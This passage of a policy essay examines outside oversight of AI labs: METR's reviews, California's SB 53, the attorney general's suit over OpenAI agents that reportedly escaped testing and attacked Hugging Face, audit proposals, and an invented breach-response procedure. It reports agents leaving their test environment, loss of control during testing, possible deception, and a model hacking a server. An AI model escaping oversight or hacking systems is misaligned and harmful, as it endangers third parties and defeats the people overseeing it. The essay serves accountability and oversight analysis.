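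Anthropic responded by planning changes to the report, and METR published a second review that took them into account. METR released both versions of its review with an explanation of the differences, so readers can see what the criticism achieved. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, but doesn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

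A second disagreement was over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for models that could speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

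A lab has obvious reasons to decide such a question the other way. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher). He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions because of that pressure, but his remark is still useful evidence because he was describing the incentives at his own company. It also shows a problem with strict rules. The more a finding would hurt the lab, the more the lab will want to avoid making it, much as a larger fine raises the bribe that a guilty manager would pay his auditor.

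After METR's criticism in May, Anthropic gave it more access in the autumn, including a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. This counts against the simplest version of the worry that reviewers must please a lab to be invited back. But one company's behaviour over half a year is limited evidence, and METR couldn't have known in May how Anthropic would react.

The terms of these reviews also varied widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR expected future work to have different terms. An unused veto may still affect what reviewers write, and readers would never have learned of a review that Anthropic had blocked.

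In its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR could state its main conclusions freely and tell readers when redactions mattered. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a decent safety reason, but a company protecting trade secrets would also want these redactions. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment where the evidence was hardest to interpret.

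## Outside review of AI labs: laws, proposals and objections

METR can disagree with Anthropic in public, but Anthropic doesn't have to accept its conclusions. Only governments and courts can make findings that are binding on a lab, and the laws that give them specific powers over AI safety are new and mostly untested.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to AI developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explained in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which include a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California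 Legislature's analysis of the bill. The attorney general enforces this through civil lawsuits (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), so a court decides whether a company broke the framework it wrote.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Mission Local reported that an official from that office told a hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", although it had looked like an obvious case. The duty covers a short list of events outside an evaluation, such as physical injury or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. OpenAI's agents had injured nobody, and they were being tested at the time. Legislators presumably did not want labs to have to report every test in which a model misbehaves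 as expected, but the exception for evaluations also helped a lab whose models had left the test.

The public would have learned little from a report anyway. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, though officials may share them with other parts of government. The state will publish yearly summaries starting in 2027, but Khari Johnson (2025) of CalMatters reported that these won't identify the models.

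SB 53 also doesn't require anyone outside a lab to check the lab's compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly outside audits. An early draft of SB 53 restored the audits but delayed them until 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law dropped them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that without outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said, "It’s unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

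### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. In mid-November he sued the company and the foundation that controls it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and tested models in an environment they could exploit, even though it knew the models were dangerous. No court has ruled on these allegations.

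The complaint's title page cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. These older laws have some advantages for Bonta. He can argue that a company misled people with any public promise, including one outside its legal framework, and he can ask the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct as well as pay penalties.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation, as Derek Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. Bonta says the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. But he writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, even poorly answered subpoenas produced an important number, though it's hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a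 loss of control.

The two sides even differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. According to OpenAI's published timeline, its staff traced the attack and then told Hugging Face. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have heard about it from Hugging Face. METR's review didn't cover this sort of question. A court could probably settle it by compelling records and testimony, but a contested lawsuit may take years.

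### New York and the European Union

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also announced a new office within the state's financial regulator to oversee AI developers. A permanent office could build the expertise to question a lab's account, whereas a prosecutor who takes on one AI case would have to hire outside experts.

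The European Union has much stronger powers on paper. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since 2 August, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission both investigates and decides, but a company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

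On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act doesn't cover the two companies' tests because it exempts research. California's reporting rule has a similar gap. Both laws deal more clearly with models that companies release than with models that escape during development.

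### When the lab writes the rule

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that SB 53 sets no standards for the contents of a framework. A lab can therefore pass easily by promising little in its framework.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for legal purposes. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said that its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI (2026) followed in May with its Frontier Governance Framework, which applies the parts of its Preparedness Framework that the company considers relevant. The Preparedness Framework also contains practices that go beyond legal requirements.

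Suppose a lab's voluntary policy promises tests by outside experts before staff use a model, while its compliance document promises only "appropriate testing". The lab skips the experts and runs a few tests itself. It has broken its voluntary policy, but a reviewer who checks its conduct against the compliance document will probably find no violation. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned the Preparedness Framework and began three months before OpenAI published its separate compliance document. In a similar dispute now, the accuser would first have to show which document counts.

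Companies have a respectable reason to keep two documents. If any sentence in an ambitious policy can lead to a fine, the company's lawyers will remove the ambitious sentences. Anthropic also argued that SB 53 would prevent labs from quietly abandoning their commitments. Weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic openly dropped its own commitment to pause training. The law may have worked as Anthropic described, since the change was made openly, but it did not preserve the commitment.

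*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the general approach. Companies know most about the technology, so the law lets them design their own safeguards and lets government check their claims. So far California has trusted companies much more than it has checked their claims, and the report concedes that the state needs better means of evaluation and fuller incident reports.

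### Checking a lab against its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that labs voluntarily let an outsider check whether they follow their own rules. The paper leaves the question of whether the rules are good enough for what it calls an adequacy review.

The reviewer can first turn the framework into a list of controls. A rule that a dangerous model needs safeguards before release might become three checks: whether somebody tested the safeguards, whether the right person signed the approval, and whether they signed it before the first user had access. Most of these checks have a definite answer, whereas people can disagree about whether safeguards are "adequate".

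Homewood and colleagues set out three versions of such a review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Policies and organization charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also incident inquiries, codebases and monitoring systems |
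| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the lab fails | Nothing has to wait | Certain actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Certain actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the lab chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Outsiders would learn almost nothing from the minimalist version. A lab could fail the review, make no changes and still truthfully announce that an independent firm had reviewed its compliance. The comprehensive version is far better, though the lab still chooses the reviewer.

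Reviews may also help before anybody writes a report. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees worked more carefully when they expected an audit and sometimes told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers. OpenAI's leaders did not receive information of that kind before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Auditing the whole company

A compliance review checks a lab against its own framework, so any weakness in the framework also weakens the review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors also compare a lab's conduct with the law and good industry practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole organization, including internal deployment and how executives make safety decisions, because a well-tested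 model can still do harm in a badly run company.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the lab is. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly assess particular systems. At level 2, they see more confidential material, take less on trust and look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading labs. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the lab. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, so even a good audit can currently miss deliberate deception.

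The levels would at least stop a lab from presenting a light review as a thorough one. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to come with a list of its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold, since a new version of a model can make an audit obsolete within days.

To protect auditors' independence, the proposal calls for standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors. It also calls for a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its checks would serve the same purpose as the repeat readings in Gujarat. Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that could win business from it.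 That is a reason to examine their claims about demand closely, but it doesn't make the safeguards worse.

### An internal auditor who answers to the board

Internal auditors are company employees who report directly to the board rather than to the managers they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes such a team for AI labs. A chief audit executive would propose a yearly plan for the board to approve, and could bring in outside specialists for technical work.

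The team could examine models, the systems around them, or how the company makes decisions. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about danger, but they need scarce experts, can delay releases and go out of date quickly. Audits of decisions are cheaper, and their findings stay current longer because a company changes its approval process less often than its models. Audits of the surrounding systems fall in between. An audit of those systems might have included sending a fake alert through OpenAI's incident process to see whether any executive heard about it.

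Companies that sign the European code of practice for general-purpose AI already agree to assign someone to check their risk management and report the results to the board. Each company decides whether that person is an employee or an outsider.

An internal auditor can search records that an outsider wouldn't know existed. The company is still judging itself, though with a better division of labour. Internal auditing works best when managers have hidden something from the directors. If the directors approved the disputed decision themselves, the auditor would be reporting to the people under suspicion.

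### Investigating accidents without punishing anyone

Audits test whether a lab's controls work. METR wants independent researchers to lead or closely review an investigation of why the models behaved as they did in a serious incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Investigators would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether they deceived anyone. Then they would look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded similar behaviour. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough version, the lab would retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing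 the basic facts earlier.

The closest precedent is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine an airline or ground a plane. Those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration. Federal law also keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. People therefore have less to fear from telling its investigators the truth than from telling a prosecutor.

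The Board also addresses, in practice, the argument that only insiders understand the technology. It invites the manufacturer and the airline to contribute engineers, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and writes the conclusions itself. It can subpoena evidence, and its five members are presidential appointees with fixed terms. METR, by contrast, can investigate only where a lab invites it and on terms the lab accepts.

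An accident board for AI would explain what happened, but someone else would have to decide whether anyone had broken the rules, as the FAA does in aviation. The board might conclude that a badly designed test taught a model to cheat, and never consider whether an executive broke the safety framework by approving that test.

### The case against outside review

Labs reasonably worry that outside reviewers will leak secrets, since reviewers might see designs that rivals or foreign governments want. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that originated with a third party. In one of their examples, somebody discovered a weakness during a security review of Amazon's cloud service and later used it to steal a bank's data. Labs can reduce the risk by keeping documents in a supervised room and recording every file that a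 reviewer opens. Many compliance questions also require no dangerous information. For example, a reviewer can check whether an approval came before a launch without access to the model. Secrecy is a stronger objection when reviewers need to assess how dangerous the model is or how much it speeds up research.

Qualified reviewers are scarce, and labs hire them. After working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers moved to Anthropic, another moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers moved to OpenAI. This is hard to fix quickly, because waiting periods before reviewers can join a lab protect independence but worsen the shortage. Fewer experts will take a job that shuts them out of the best-paying employers. But ordinary auditors can do much of the work of checking approvals and reporting lines, which leaves specialists free to run the tests.

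Another objection is that outside review may be too slow. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases occur about every 110 days, so a lab with a yearly review could release three models between visits. Reviews after a release or an incident would help. A reviewer can also separate the urgent decision on whether to suspend a model from the slower finding on whether anybody broke a rule. Even a late finding has some value if it settles how an ambiguous rule applies to the next model.

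The objection about disclosure is the most troubling, because much of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the labs. Anthropic reported break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed, and it might have searched less hard if every discovery brought a fine. Employees may also write less down if they expect a reviewer to read it. Aviation deals with this through a confidential reporting system that NASA runs. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually escapes the penalty, though not if the violation involved an accident or a crime. Labs could get similar leniency for reporting their own incidents and heavier penalties for hiding them.

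Leniency doesn't help if a lab never looks for violations. In August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, which would make it harder for labs to avoid looking. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that the new duties could make it harder for smaller labs to compete with large ones, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. Legislators can limit the damage to competition by keeping the revenue threshold, but that would exempt any small company with a dangerous model.

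Finally, reviewers who need a lab's permission to enter may soften their criticism. Brundage and colleagues' standard contracts would make it harder for a lab to seek out a lenient auditor, but a voluntary contract can lapse. A legal right of entry would remove most of this pressure, but it would make reviewers depend on a government. A government can cut their budget or lose interest, as the American office for research integrity has found.

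### How labs differ from other organizations

Most cases against police officers, priests and professors begin with a person who knows that something went wrong. When a lab wrongly decides that a model is below a threshold, there may be no victim, or millions of people may be put at slight risk and never hear about it. A system that waits for complaints would miss most such errors. To catch them, the system needs reports from employees, for whom SB 53 requires an anonymous channel, and checks that happen without a complaint.

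The lab also holds nearly all the evidence. Nobody outside a lab can check its safety report against its test logs, whereas sceptical scientists could check Macchiarini's papers against hospital records. But the evidence can be unusually good. An AI agent's transcript records its actions, and investigators can rerun the model under slightly different conditions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, which is impossible with a person.

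The hardest difference to deal with is that an officer either hit the prisoner or didn't, while a lab deciding whether to release a model has to judge future risk. A reckless release may turn out well and a sensible one badly, so reviewers can't judge the decision by its result alone. They have to ask what the lab knew at the time, whether it followed its rules and whether its estimate of the risk was sound. A lab can make this easier by writing down before a test which result would mean the model had crossed the threshold. That makes it much harder to argue afterwards that the wording was ambiguous.

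### An illustration: a suspected breach during internal use

This example is invented, and no lab is known to use the procedure it illustrates. A lab's framework bans staff from using any model above a certain hacking threshold until the lab has added safeguards. On 1 March an executive approves a new model for staff use because tests put it below the threshold. On 9 March an engineer sees the model break into a well-defended server during routine work and mentions it only to his team. On 16 March a second engineer sees it happen again and files a report.

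The lab has a contract with a standing panel of three outsiders. An accreditation body appoints them for fixed terms and pays them from a fund that all large labs contribute to.

| Deadline | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The second engineer | Reports through a channel that reaches the safety officer and the panel simultaneously |
| 2 hours | Head of infrastructure | Stops automatic deletion, copies the model and all relevant records to storage that nobody can edit, and sends the panel a digital fingerprint of the copy |
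| 24 hours | A director who had no part in the approval | Suspends staff use or gives the panel written reasons not to, which it may overrule |
| 24 hours | The lab's lawyers | Notify the state if people are in imminent danger |
| Day 3 | The panel | Sets the dates and questions after hearing the lab's comments |
| Day 12 | Two lab engineers and two outside testers | Report the facts and repeat a random fifth of the original tests |
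| Day 15 | The panel | Makes its findings |
| Day 15 | The lab's lawyers | File any other incident report that the law requires |
| Day 22 | The lab or the engineer who reported | May ask a second panel to review the findings |
| Day 30 | The panel | Publishes its decision, or announces that a review is under way |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the files. If anyone changes a file later, recalculating the code gives a different result, so the panel can detect tampering without storing the lab's secrets. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used. In this case the copy should also include staff messages and the approval form, because the panel is judging people as well as a model.

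The panel finds that the model was above the threshold and that the executive's approval on 1 March was reasonable, given the tests she had. But it finds that the lab broke its framework from 9 March, when one of its teams had strong evidence, until the director suspended staff use on 17 March. A lab that set the scope of its own review could have asked only about the approval and published a true report that cleared everybody. If the tests had been inconclusive, the panel would have treated the model as above the threshold until better tests were available.

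The published decision contains the questions, findings, reasons and votes, along with a list of redactions and the reason for each. It leaves out the engineers' names and the methods the model used to break in. The lab's board and the state receive the full version.

Under this procedure, the lab would lose 300 days of model use a year if employees filed 20 reports and each led to a 15-day suspension. The director therefore has to let work continue when a report is weak, and the panel should reopen a random sample of those cases to check her judgment. The procedure also depends on the second engineer speaking up. If she had kept quiet like her colleague, the panel would have heard nothing unless outsiders were also checking a random sample of the logs.
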